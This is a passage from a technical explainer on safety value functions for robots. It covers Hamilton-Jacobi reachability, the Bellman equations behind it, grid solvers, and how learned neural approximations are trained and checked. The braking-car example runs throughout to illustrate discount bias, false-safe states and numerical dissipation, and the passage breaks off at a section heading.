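# Checking learned safety value functions against numerical reachability and simulated robots

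## What is a safety value function, and why can it not always be computed exactly?

A safety value function gives every situation a robot can be in a number that measures how close the robot will come to failure from then on, assuming the best control that its motors and brakes allow. If the number is positive, the robot can avoid failure, but if it is negative, no control can prevent failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Control engineers compute these functions by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method with roots in the theory of differential games, and have applied it to aircraft landing, drones and robot arms. The standard computation works only for models with a handful of variables. For larger models, researchers train a neural network to approximate the function and must then check whether the approximation is accurate.

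### From distance to value

The *state* x of a robot is everything about it that affects its future motion, such as position, heading and speed. The *control* u is what the robot's computer can choose at each moment, within fixed limits, such as an acceleration or a steering rate. The *dynamics* ẋ = f(x, u) give the state's rate of change, ẋ, for a given state and control.

The *failure set* contains the states the robot must never enter, typically those in which its body overlaps an obstacle. A *safety margin* ℓ(x) is a function of the state x that is positive outside this set and negative inside it. The usual choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle, or minus the depth of the overlap if the robot overlaps one.

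The margin describes only the present instant. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies the basic problem of safety-critical control as follows: actions that violate nothing now can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. The value function therefore looks ahead:

V*(x) = max over controls u(·) of min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t))

For each plan of control over the whole future, the formula takes the smallest margin along the resulting motion. V*(x) is the largest value that any plan can achieve for this smallest margin. Only the worst moment counts, so a robot that keeps five metres clear for an hour and then passes a post with ten centimetres to spare scores 0.1. Since the present is one of the moments, V*(x) is never larger than the current margin ℓ(x).

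Take a car at distance p from a wall, driving straight at it with speed v, whose brakes can slow it by at most a. The margin is ℓ = p. The best plan is to brake fully at once, which stops the car after v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres, so

V*(p, v) = p − v²/(2a)

With a = 5 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop. From 12 m away its value is +2, because it can stop with 2 m to spare. From 8 m away its value is −2, because it would come to rest 2 m past the wall's surface if the wall did not stop it. Its margin is still 8 m, but it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with the brakes full on. Doubling the speed to 20 m/s quadruples the braking distance to 40 m. A car driving away from the wall has V* = p.

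Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral dissertation from the Technical University of Berlin, works through the same example and highlights the difference ℓ − V*. Here the difference equals the braking distance, which depends on the car's speed and brakes but not on the wall's position.

Sign conventions differ between papers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), measures violation instead of clearance, so its value function is zero where the robot can avoid failure and positive where it cannot.

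### The safe set and the tube

The states with positive value form the *safe set*. Its edge, where the value is zero, is the *zero level set*. For the car, this is the curve p = v²/(2a). Many authors count the edge as safe too, which makes little practical difference.

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this set, including its edge, is the largest one in which the robot can remain forever. From any state in the set, some plan keeps the margin non-negative at all times. Every state along that plan also has a non-negative value, so the robot never has to leave the set. A larger set would have to contain a state with negative value, from which every plan eventually enters the failure set.

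The states on the unsafe side of the edge make up the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the robot cannot avoid failure within a given time horizon. It is called "backward" because the calculation starts at the failure set and works back in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, distinguishes the tube from the backward reachable *set*, which covers only failure at the exact end of the horizon. Safety analysis requires the tube because it must also count collisions that happen earlier.

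A calculation with too short a horizon can classify an unsafe state as safe. In one second of full braking from 10 m/s, the car covers 7.5 m. A car 8 m from the wall is therefore outside the one-second tube by half a metre, but it hits the wall about a tenth of a second after the horizon ends. A two-second horizon is long enough for any car at 10 m/s or less, because the car has stopped by then. V* as defined above has no time limit, but many published calculations do, and in those "safe" means safe for that length of time.

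Avoiding failure is often not the whole task. A car with a flat battery 40 m from the wall is safe forever and useless. In a *reach-avoid problem* the robot must reach a target without first entering the failure set. If g(x) is a second margin, positive inside the target, the value becomes

V(x) = max over u(·) and t of min{ g(x(t)), smallest ℓ met up to time t }

The reach-avoid value function is positive when some plan gets the robot into the target at some time t without violating safety before then. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) defines the set of states where the value is positive as the backward reach-avoid tube. The robot should be inside this tube, but outside an ordinary backward reachable tube.

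### The equation behind the value

Nobody can try out every plan for the whole future. Dynamic programming replaces that search with a condition linking each state to its immediate successors. Let time advance in short steps. Then, as in *CrossSafe* (2026) and many other papers, the value satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state) }

The smallest margin over the whole future is the smaller of the current margin and the smallest margin from the next step onward. The robot picks the control that leads to the best next state. A safety value function uses a minimum where the value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning use a sum of rewards over time.

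We can check this with the car, starting at 12 m and 10 m/s and using a step of 0.1 seconds. Full braking brings it to 11.025 m at 9.5 m/s, where V* = 11.025 − 9.025 = 2. Coasting brings it to 11 m at 10 m/s, where V* = 11 − 10 = 1. The best next value is 2 and the current margin is 12. The smaller of these is 2, which matches V* = 12 − 10 = 2 at the starting state.

As the steps shrink towards zero, the Bellman equation turns into a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, which gives the field its name:

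min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) } = 0

∇V is the gradient of V, so the second term is the fastest rate at which any control can make the value rise. In plain words, at each state one of two things holds. Either the worst moment is right now and the value equals the margin, or the worst moment lies ahead and the best the robot can do is to hold the value steady. Under full braking the car's value stays at 2 all the way to standstill, where its margin is 2 as well. (Value functions usually have kinks where no gradient exists, and mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution, the viscosity solution, to deal with them.)

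The true value function is not the only solution to the equation. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) points out that any constant that never exceeds the margin also satisfies it. Suppose the car's model covers positions down to 5 m behind the wall's surface, so that ℓ is never below −5. The function that equals −5 everywhere then satisfies the equation at every state, yet it labels the whole road unsafe. Grid solvers avoid this problem by starting from V = ℓ at the end of the horizon and stepping backward. Methods that search for a solution directly lack this starting condition, and one common remedy is a discount factor, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses. A good fit to the equation is therefore weak evidence by itself that a learned function is correct, and the function also has to be checked against something outside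 the equation.

### Wind, ice and opponents

So far the robot has been alone with its controls. Real motion also depends on a *disturbance* d, a bounded input that the controller does not choose, such as wind, model error or another vehicle. Worst-case analysis treats it as an adversary:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

The controller maximizes the value and the disturbance minimizes it. The disturbance moves second, so it can depend on the control it responds to, but not on later ones. Bansal and colleagues justify this order even for disturbances like wind, which does not react to a pilot, because a guarantee has to cover every disturbance that might occur, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen control. The disturbance can also be a real opponent. In their example, one aircraft supplies the control and another supplies the disturbance,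 and the failure set contains the states in which the two are less than five miles apart horizontally.

Suppose that slippery patches can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the car brakes at 4 m/s², and its stopping distance from 10 m/s grows from 10 m to 12.5 m. The value for the car at 12 m from the wall therefore falls from +2 to −0.5. It changes only because the analyst assumed a different bound on how much the road surface can reduce braking, and a safe set always depends on such a bound.

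### What a grid costs

Few robots have a formula for their value, as the braking car does, so the standard substitute is to approximate it on a grid. The solver places points along each axis of the state, stores one number for each combination, and sets each number to ℓ at that point at the end of the horizon. It then steps backward in time. At every point it estimates the gradient from neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance, updates the number, and caps it at ℓ. For a problem without a time limit, it repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The result approximates V*, and the errors can be small if the grid is fine.

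The trouble is the number of points. With 100 per axis and 8 bytes per value, a single copy of the table takes up the following:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 MB |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 80 GB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB |

Each additional variable multiplies the memory by 100, and the computing time grows at least as fast because the solver processes every point at every step. The car needs two variables, and a car that can also steer needs at least three. A common model of a quadrotor drone has 13, which would need 8 × 10²⁶ bytes of memory.

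Measured run times confirm this. In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) wrote a solver designed for speed and ran it on a 16-thread desktop processor. It took 0.56 seconds to solve a three-dimensional problem with 100 grid points per axis, and 19 seconds to solve a four-dimensional one with 60 per axis. A six-dimensional problem took about 24 hours, even with only 25 points per axis. That grid is coarse. Over 50 m of road, 25 points are about 2 m apart, which is the car's entire margin when it starts braking at 12 m. Bui and colleagues regard six dimensions as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory, and Ganai and colleagues also report that six is the most dimensions for which grid methods have been deployed.

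This limit has exceptions. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller parts, solve each part and recombine the answers, which has produced reachable sets for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover. For linear systems, a formula gives the value at a single state without a grid. Both approaches depend on structure that many robots lack.

Even for a small problem, a grid solution is valid for only one failure set. If the robot comes round a corner and sees a new obstacle, the failure set changes and the solver has to start again, which according to Derajić takes seconds to minutes for models with only a few variables. A neural network Vθ(x) that approximates V* stores no table and produces a value in a fraction of that time, but there is no guarantee that the value is correct.

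### What the value is for

The main use of a safety value is in a *safety filter*, a runtime rule that overrides a robot's intended action when the value gets too low. The filter works the same way whether the action comes from a planner, a learned policy or a human driver. In the simplest design, the robot carries out the intended action as long as the value is above a small threshold. At the threshold, the filter instead applies the control that makes the value rise fastest, or fall slowest. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) explains how to get this control from the value function: choose the one that pushes the state most strongly along the gradient of V, towards higher values. Other designs, known as control barrier functions, step in earlier and change the intended action as little as possible while limiting how fast the value may fall. This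 limit tightens to zero at the edge of the safe set.

With the exact V*, the filter does not intervene on a car moving at 10 m/s until it is just over 10 m from the wall, and then it brakes hard. If a learned value is 3 m too low, the filter brakes at 13 m and the car stops 3 m short of the wall, which wastes some road and may annoy the driver. If the learned value is 3 m too high, the filter does not brake until the car is 7 m away, and the car hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s. Every state at 10 m/s between 7 m and 10 m from the wall is a *false-safe state*, one that the learned function predicts is safe but that leads to failure. The average size of the error over all states is the same for both functions, although only one of them causes a crash.

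The edge of the safe set gets so much attention because a small error there can flip the sign of the value, while an error of 3 m at a distance of 60 m changes nothing the filter does at this speed. Derajić adds that the gradient can be wrong even where the sign is right, in which case the filter intervenes in time but steers the wrong way. Some designers add a buffer. Wang and colleagues, who use the value as a constraint inside a motion planner, require it to stay above a small positive number instead of above zero. Such a buffer covers only errors smaller than itself, so choosing its size requires some knowledge of how large the errors are.

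A learned value function Vθ can be checked in two ways. If the problem is small enough to solve with a formula or on a grid, one can compare Vθ with this *reference solution* state by state. A false-safe state is then one where Vθ is positive and the reference is negative. Larger problems have no reference solution, so one simulates the robot instead. Each *rollout* starts at some state x, runs the robot under a controller, and records the smallest margin reached, the rollout value J(x). Here a false-safe state is one with positive Vθ from which the simulated robot enters the failure set. Derajić and colleagues use both checks in *VertexCBF*. They ran rollouts on all 15 of their test systems, which have between 2 and 13 state variables, and reported the false-safe rate as the share of predicted-safe starting states whose rollouts failed. For the seven systems with at most four variables,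 they also compared the learned safe sets with a numerical solution. They checked the other eight, including the quadrotor, only with rollouts.

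## How is a safety value function learned, and what errors does learning leave?

Researchers train a network Vθ to approximate V* in two main ways. Reinforcement learning uses recorded or simulated motion and needs no formula for the dynamics. The other method uses that formula to train the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. Neither method normally has true values to train on, so both train the network for consistency, meaning that its value at one state should fit its values at neighbouring states. The learned values can still be wrong by metres even when they are almost perfectly consistent.

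### Learning from single steps

The Bellman equation V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state)} suggests computing V by starting with any guess, evaluating the right-hand side at every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. This works if the updates shrink the errors in the first guess toward zero. They do when the update is a *contraction*, which means that each update shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor.

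*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses the constant solutions from the previous section to prove that the update above is not a contraction. If no margin is below −5, the update leaves the guesses "−6 everywhere" and "−7 everywhere" unchanged, so they stay 1 apart. Unlike a grid solver, a network starts from random weights and keeps making new errors as it trains.

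The standard remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. They add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1−γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability 1−γ it ends now, and only the current margin counts. This update is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most 1 m at every state, choosing the best next state and taking the smaller of two numbers cannot widen that difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γ metres. The discounted equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still builds on this update. Ganai and colleagues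 also describe a variant that contracts faster.

In practice the network usually takes a state and a control and outputs Q(x, u), the value of applying u now and the best controls afterwards. V(x) is then the largest Q(x, u) over all controls. Training repeats these steps:

1. The robot applies some control u in state x and arrives in state x′. The program stores x, u, ℓ(x) and x′.
2. The program computes a target, y = (1−γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }, often with a second, slowly updated copy of the network so that the targets do not jump around.
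3. It adjusts the network's weights to move Q(x, u) towards y.
4. As training proceeds, it raises γ towards 1.

The last step is included because learning converges quickly to the wrong function when γ is low, and more slowly to nearly the right one when γ is close to 1. If every state is updated exactly and γ = 0.8, an initial error of 10 m falls below 1 mm after 42 updates. This takes 917 updates with γ = 0.99 and about nine million with γ = 0.999999. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) start at γ = 0.8 and repeatedly halve the gap between γ and 1 until γ reaches 0.999999. When they started at 0.99 instead, convergence was extremely slow and the network did not learn the function well.

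### Discounting makes doomed states look safe

Suppose the robot is 1 m clear of an obstacle, but even the best control leads to a state with value −0.5. The robot is doomed, and its true value is −0.5. The discounted equation gives

- with γ = 0.6: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = +0.1
- with γ = 0.9: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35

At γ = 0.6 the sign is wrong, so this is a false-safe state even without any fitting error. In this example, the sign is correct only if γ exceeds 2/3.

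Discounting biases the value only upward, so the discounted value is never below V*. This is because the discounted update averages the current margin ℓ(x) with a minimum that is never larger than ℓ(x), and so never gives less than the undiscounted update. The discounted safe set therefore contains the true safe set plus some states from which failure is unavoidable.

The averaging repeats at every step, so the total error is larger than one step suggests. Take the braking car from the previous section at 10 m/s, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The true edge of the safe set is 10 m from the wall. Solving the discounted equation exactly puts the edge at 5.2 m for γ = 0.9, 9.3 m for γ = 0.99 and 9.93 m for γ = 0.999. A safety filter that waits until 9.3 m lets the car hit the wall at 2.6 m/s, and one that waits until 5.2 m lets it hit at 6.9 m/s. The length of the time step matters just as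 much, so a paper's γ is hard to interpret without it. With γ = 0.99 but steps of 0.01 seconds, the edge moves from 9.3 m to about 5.6 m, because the discount applies ten times as often.

Raising the threshold could correct for the bias. Akametalu and colleagues discount somewhat differently, but their values are also never below the true ones. They show that if the worst moment always comes within some known time τ, then every unsafe state has a value of at most L(1 − e^(−rτ)), where L is the largest margin and r is the discount rate. In their first test problem, r is 0.1 and τ is 2, so the threshold is 18% of L. If margins go up to 60 m, the filter has to treat every state with a value below 11 m as possibly unsafe.

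Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, object to any discounting. They argue that the robot may be unable to stay in an approximately safe set, and that a threshold does not fix this. They keep the undiscounted equation but label each state only as safe or unsafe. They prove that one solution labels every state unsafe and that every other solution describes a set the robot can stay in forever. To keep the network from learning the all-unsafe solution, they add known safe states to the training data. However, the proof applies to exact solutions, and a trained classifier satisfies the equation only at the states in its data.

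### In reach-avoid problems the bias is reversed

Hsu and colleagues derive a discounted equation for reach-avoid problems. With g(x) as the target margin and with signs changed so that positive means success, it is

V(x) = (1−γ) min{ ℓ(x), g(x) } + γ min{ ℓ(x), max{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) } }

The second part is the undiscounted equation. The robot must be clear of the failure set now, and it must either be in the target already or be able to move to a state from which it can succeed. The first part again covers the case where the run ends immediately. An early end counts against the robot here because it has not reached the target, whereas in an avoid-only problem it counts in the robot's favour because the robot has not entered the failure set.

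Suppose ℓ = 1, g = −0.5 and the best next value is +0.3, so the robot can succeed. With γ = 0.6 the equation gives 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.02, which wrongly rejects the state. With γ = 0.9 it gives +0.22. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set always lies inside the true one, never shrinks as γ rises, and under mild conditions approaches the true set as γ goes to 1. They note that the avoid-only equation has no such guarantee.

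This makes reach-avoid learning more attractive for safety, but the theorem applies to the exact solution of the equation. When Hsu and colleagues solved a two-variable problem with a table of 81 × 241 states, the learned sets stayed inside the true set for every γ. When they used a neural network, the sets mostly stayed inside, with some errors near the edge.

### Training on the equation itself

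Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, avoid discounting by setting a finite horizon T. The value then depends on the state x and the time t, and satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d), ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

The network takes x and t as inputs. At each training step, the program draws random states and times, computes the network's derivatives there, and evaluates the left-hand side of the equation. This gives the *residual*, which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. Training reduces the average size of the residual. It requires a formula for f, but no recorded motion or grid. For many robots, the best control and the worst disturbance then follow directly from the gradient.

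Three design choices make this work. First, Bansal and Tomlin rule out constant solutions by penalizing deviation from ℓ at time T. Later versions write the network as Vθ(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t) × (network output), which equals ℓ at time T for any weights. Second, Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions inside the network. ReLU units, the popular alternative, produce a function made of linear pieces whose gradient jumps between pieces, and both the residual and the safety controller depend on the gradient. Third, training starts at time T and gradually extends to earlier times, since the value at each time depends on the values after it.

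This method gives values without the discount bias when it works, but the training loss may not reveal when it fails. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) reports that plain DeepReach can be far from the true value even when its loss is low. On a drone that only moves up and down, it converged to a far too optimistic safe set. On a model race car with seven variables, the network stayed at V = ℓ, which would be correct only for a car that can stop instantly.

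### Why a small average residual proves little

For example, the braking car's true value is V* = p − v²/10. A function W could equal V* at speeds up to 8 m/s and V* + 3 at speeds above 8.01 m/s, with a straight ramp in between.

W satisfies the equation exactly everywhere except on the ramp between 8 and 8.01 m/s. Below 8 m/s, W is correct. Above 8.01 m/s, full braking holds V* steady, so it also holds V* + 3 steady, and W is still below the margin. On the ramp, braking would make W drop steeply, so coasting is better, but W still falls by about 8 m per second. The residual there is therefore about −8. If the training states are spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, only one in 2,000 lies on the ramp, and the average size of the residual is 0.004. Halving the width of the ramp halves that average. Yet W is 3 m too high at every speed above 8.01 m/s, and a filter that uses it at 10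 m/s brakes at 7 m instead of 10 m.

The residual measures where a function violates the equation, but the resulting error appears at every state whose trajectory later passes through that region. Fixing the value at the final time T does not prevent this, because a network can be correct at T and still introduce the same error at earlier times.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, prove that a small loss can leave a large error for a related class of control equations. For one such equation, they construct functions that satisfy the end condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small average residual, but are arbitrarily far from the true solution. Their average uses the p-th power of the residual, with p up to a quarter of the number of state variables n. The usual squared loss has p = 2, so the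 result applies to it when n is at least 8. They also prove that a small loss does imply a small error if p grows in proportion to n.

Their equations contain random noise and add up costs over time, so the theorem does not cover the reachability equation. The car example suggests that reachability is no easier, since the problem appeared there with only two variables. At least the general idea of their remedy carries over. They train on the *largest* residual instead of the average, by searching for the points where the network violates the equation most and reducing the violation there. In the car example, this search would have to find the ramp, where the residual is 8, and it would not be guaranteed to do so.

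### Adding labels from model predictive control

Feng and colleagues train the network to match labels computed separately from the equation, using *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans by trying out control sequences on a model of the robot. For each sampled state, they simulate 100 random variations of a control sequence, keep the one whose smallest margin is largest, and vary that one again, for ten rounds. The smallest margin on the best run becomes the label for that state. Later states on the same run also get labels without further simulation, so 300 starting states for the drone gave about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

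These labels err in the opposite direction from discounting. No sampled sequence can do better than the best possible control, so a label never exceeds the true value, apart from small simulation errors. It can be well below the true value if the search misses a good manoeuvre, which becomes more likely over long horizons.

Training first uses only the labels, then adds the residual and extends the horizon backward in time, as in DeepReach. Each time the horizon grows by 0.2 seconds, the program makes new labels from short MPC runs, using the network's own value at the end of each run. This keeps the runs short, but the labels may no longer be pessimistic, because errors in the network's value can pass into them. A final phase puts an extra weight of 100 on states where the network's value is positive but the label is negative.

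Neither ingredient was enough by itself. A network trained only on labels, about ten million for the drone, learned a function too noisy to certify a safe set. The method also needed the backward extension in time, without which it recovered no usable safe set for a 13-variable quadrotor.

### Attempts to escape the discount trade-off

The discount factor γ has to be well below 1 for stable training but close to 1 for the learned value function to be correct. Three papers from 2026 try to separate these two requirements.

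*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the one-step target with one that uses the smallest margin over a random number n of recorded steps. The average n is 1/(1−λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. The target includes the network's own value at the last state only with probability cⁿ, where c is a constant below 1. Any such c gives a contraction, and raising λ towards 1 brings the solution closer to the undiscounted value. With λ = 0.99 and c = 0.95, each update shrinks errors to at most 16% of their previous size, compared with 99% for one-step targets at γ = 0.99.

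The contraction is this strong because the target now consists mostly of observed margins, so the method needs long recordings. The learned values are also still somewhat optimistic, because leaving out later margins can only raise a minimum. At λ = 0.99, the observed stretch includes a failure 100 steps ahead only 37% of the time. The learned function is the value of whichever controller produced the recordings, here a humanoid robot's walking policy. A negative value means that this controller will fail, although a better one might not.

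Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction without any discount. They cut the horizon into time slices and solve them one at a time, starting from the last:

V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), (1−β) V(x, t + Δt) + β max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) }

Here Δt is the spacing between slices, Δs is the length of a small trial movement, and β = Δt/(Δs + Δt). The update resembles the discounted equation, but the term with weight 1−β is the already computed value at the next slice instead of the current margin, so it does not pull the answer towards ℓ. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact scheme converges to the true value as both steps shrink to zero. Equal steps give β = 0.5, which is a strong contraction, but shrinking Δs while Δt stays fixed pushes β towards 1 and weakens the contraction.

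They also simulate the robot from each training state and use the smaller of the simulated value and the equation's value. This guards against false-safe states, as long as the later slices that supply the end of the simulated value are accurate.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the discount but apply it differently. They multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. A negative margin stays negative under such a factor, so the sign of the value survives. For an avoid problem the equation becomes

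V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), γ max over u of V(next state) }

The doomed state from above, with ℓ = 1 and a best next value of −0.5, now gets a value of −0.3 for γ = 0.6 and −0.45 for γ = 0.9. Both values are correctly negative, and the update is still a contraction.

The drawback is that, without a time limit, the factor shrinks every distant margin towards zero. A state from which the robot can stay safe forever gets a value of exactly 0, and one from which failure is unavoidable but far off gets a value just below 0. A small fitting error in a network can therefore make one look like the other. A finite horizon keeps the safe values positive, though still compressed. The value is also no longer a distance in metres, so a designer cannot add a buffer of, say, half a metre.

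### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Many of these papers prove that their methods converge. Hsu and colleagues prove that reach-avoid Q-learning converges with probability 1 if the program stores a separate number for each combination of state and control, keeps trying every combination forever, and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate. But a table with one entry per state is a grid, and it runs out of memory at the same number of variables as a grid solver, so the theorem covers the problems for which learning is least needed. Hsu and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to deep networks. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* also analyses convergence for finite tables but uses networks in its experiments.

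The proof fails for networks because adjusting the shared weights to fit one state also changes the values at other states. The exact update shrinks the largest error, but fitting a network to the result can increase it again.

Some theorems do allow for fitting errors. Akametalu and colleagues cite a classical result for contractions: if one more update would change a function by at most δ at any state, the function is within δ/(1−γ) of the exact solution. Lee and colleagues use a bound from approximate dynamic programming for the controller that one derives from the learned values. In the long run, the value this controller achieves is within

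(ε + 2βδ)/(1−β)²

of the best possible. Here β is the contraction factor, δ is the largest fitting error in any update, and ε is the largest loss from choosing controls imperfectly. With β = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.00198/0.0001 = 19.8. In metres, a network that fits every update to within a millimetre at every state could still yield a controller that does 19.8 m worse than the best one. That is almost twice the car's braking distance from 10 m/s, so the bound has no practical use here. It does not show that the real error is anywhere near that large.

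For the discounted equation, β equals γ. The car then shows how the guarantee weakens as the bias shrinks, again with δ = 1 mm, ε = 0 and steps of 0.1 seconds:

| γ | Edge of the safe set at 10 m/s (true edge: 10 m) | Bound on the error in the value | Bound on the controller's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.24 m | 0.01 m | 0.18 m |
| 0.99 | 9.31 m | 0.1 m | 19.8 m |
| 0.999 | 9.93 m | 1 m | 1,998 m |

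Both bounds limit the distance to the solution of the *discounted* equation. In the first row the bounds are tight, but that solution puts the edge almost 5 m too close to the wall.

With β = 0.5, *Contract2Reach* lowers the bound for the same δ to 0.004 m and has no discount bias, but this holds only within a single time slice. An error in one slice can carry over in full to all earlier slices, and each new fit may add its own error, so errors can build up over a long horizon.

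All these bounds also depend on δ, the largest fitting error over every state, including states that never appeared in training. Nobody knows δ, and a training loss doesn't measure it, since that loss is an average over only the states used in training.

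## How is a learned value function compared with a numerical solution?

On a problem with few state variables, researchers can compare the network with a reference solution to measure its error, which the convergence theorems do not determine. This only works if the reference is accurate and solves the same problem as the network. A grid solution has its own errors, which can be as large as the network's, and the two computations often differ in their discount, time horizon or available controls.

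### Stepping backward on a grid

Take the braking car again, on a grid with points 0.5 m apart in position and 0.5 m/s apart in speed. Every point starts with its margin, V = p, and each update covers a short time step Δt. To estimate the gradient, the solver uses the neighbours that the car can move towards: the point closer to the wall, because the car is driving forward, and the point with a lower speed, because the car can brake. If the braking b can be anything from 0 to 5 m/s², the update is

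new V(p, v) = min{ p, max over b of [ w₀ V(p, v) + w₁ V(p − Δp, v) + w₂ V(p, v − Δv) ] }

with w₁ = vΔt/Δp, w₂ = bΔt/Δv and w₀ = 1 − w₁ − w₂. The new value is a weighted average of three old values, capped at the margin. With Δt = 0.02 s, the point at 12 m and 10 m/s changes from 12 to 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 11.5 + 0.2 × 12 = 11.8 in the first step. An actual car would be at 11.801 m after braking for 0.02 seconds.

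A longer time step would not work on this grid. At the top speed of 20 m/s, the two neighbours already have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the point's own weight, w₀, is zero. A longer step would make w₀ negative, because the car would move past the neighbouring points in one step. A finer grid therefore needs shorter time steps as well as more points.

Most researchers compute the numerical solution with existing software. Ian Mitchell's Level Set Toolbox for MATLAB is the classic solver, and many reachability papers use it through a package called helperOC. The newer OptimizedDP, by Bui and colleagues, runs the same kind of computation from Python. "Level set" refers to how these programs represent a set, as the states where a function on the grid is above or below zero.

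### Why the numbers approach the true value

Because V* has no gradient at its kinks, it is not obvious that a finer grid gives a better answer. Guy Barles and Panagiotis Souganidis proved a general theorem about this in 1991, which Lee and colleagues use for their own scheme in *Contract2Reach*. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The scheme is *monotone*, meaning that raising an old value never lowers a new one.
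- It is *stable*, meaning that the values stay within bounds that do not depend on the spacing.
- It is *consistent*, meaning that for smooth functions the update approaches the differential equation as the steps shrink.
- The equation obeys a *comparison principle*, which rules out a second solution with the same values at the final time.

Under these conditions, the numbers converge to the viscosity solution, which for reachability is V*.

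The car's update is monotone because all three weights are non-negative. It is stable because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. True value functions are monotone in the same sense, so if a wall moves back and the margin grows at some states, no state becomes less safe.

A scheme can violate this condition while looking more accurate. Suppose the solver estimates the slope in speed from the neighbours on both sides, which is exact for a parabola like v²/10. The neighbour at the higher speed then gets a negative weight, so a small error there pushes the computed value in the opposite direction. With simple time steps like the ones above, the resulting oscillations can grow from one step to the next.

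### How far the grid moves the edge

After about four seconds' worth of steps, the value at 12 m and 10 m/s settles at 1.5, although the true value is 2. The average on the grid corresponds to a car that keeps each speed for 0.1 seconds and then drops by 0.5 m/s, instead of slowing down smoothly. Such a car needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. In general, this scheme puts the edge at v(v + Δv)/(2a) instead of v²/(2a):

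| Spacing in speed | Computed edge at 10 m/s | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 12 m | 2 m |
| 1 m/s | 11 m | 1 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 10.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 10.1 m | 0.1 m |

This error is called *numerical dissipation*, because the one-sided slope acts like a small amount of diffusion added to the equation. Diffusion lowers peaks, fills valleys and rounds off kinks. The car's value curves downward as a function of speed, so diffusion lowers it and the error is conservative. Where the value curves upward, diffusion raises it and can make doomed states look safe.

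The amount of dissipation also depends on the solver. If wind or an opponent also acts on the robot, it is harder to tell which neighbour the state will move towards. Many solvers therefore use the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, which takes the slope from both sides and adds enough dissipation to keep every weight non-negative. The dissipation must be large enough for the fastest possible change along each axis. If the solver uses one limit for the whole grid and that limit is twice the car's actual braking, the error in the table roughly doubles.

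A grid can also miss an obstacle completely. If a post 20 cm thick stands midway between two grid points 50 cm apart, both points are 15 cm clear of its surface. Every margin on the grid is then positive, and the solver does not detect the post.

Higher-order formulas, which fit curves through more points, reduce the error greatly where the value is smooth but much less at kinks. They are usually not strictly monotone, so the theorem does not cover them, but they work well in practice.

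### Testing the reference first

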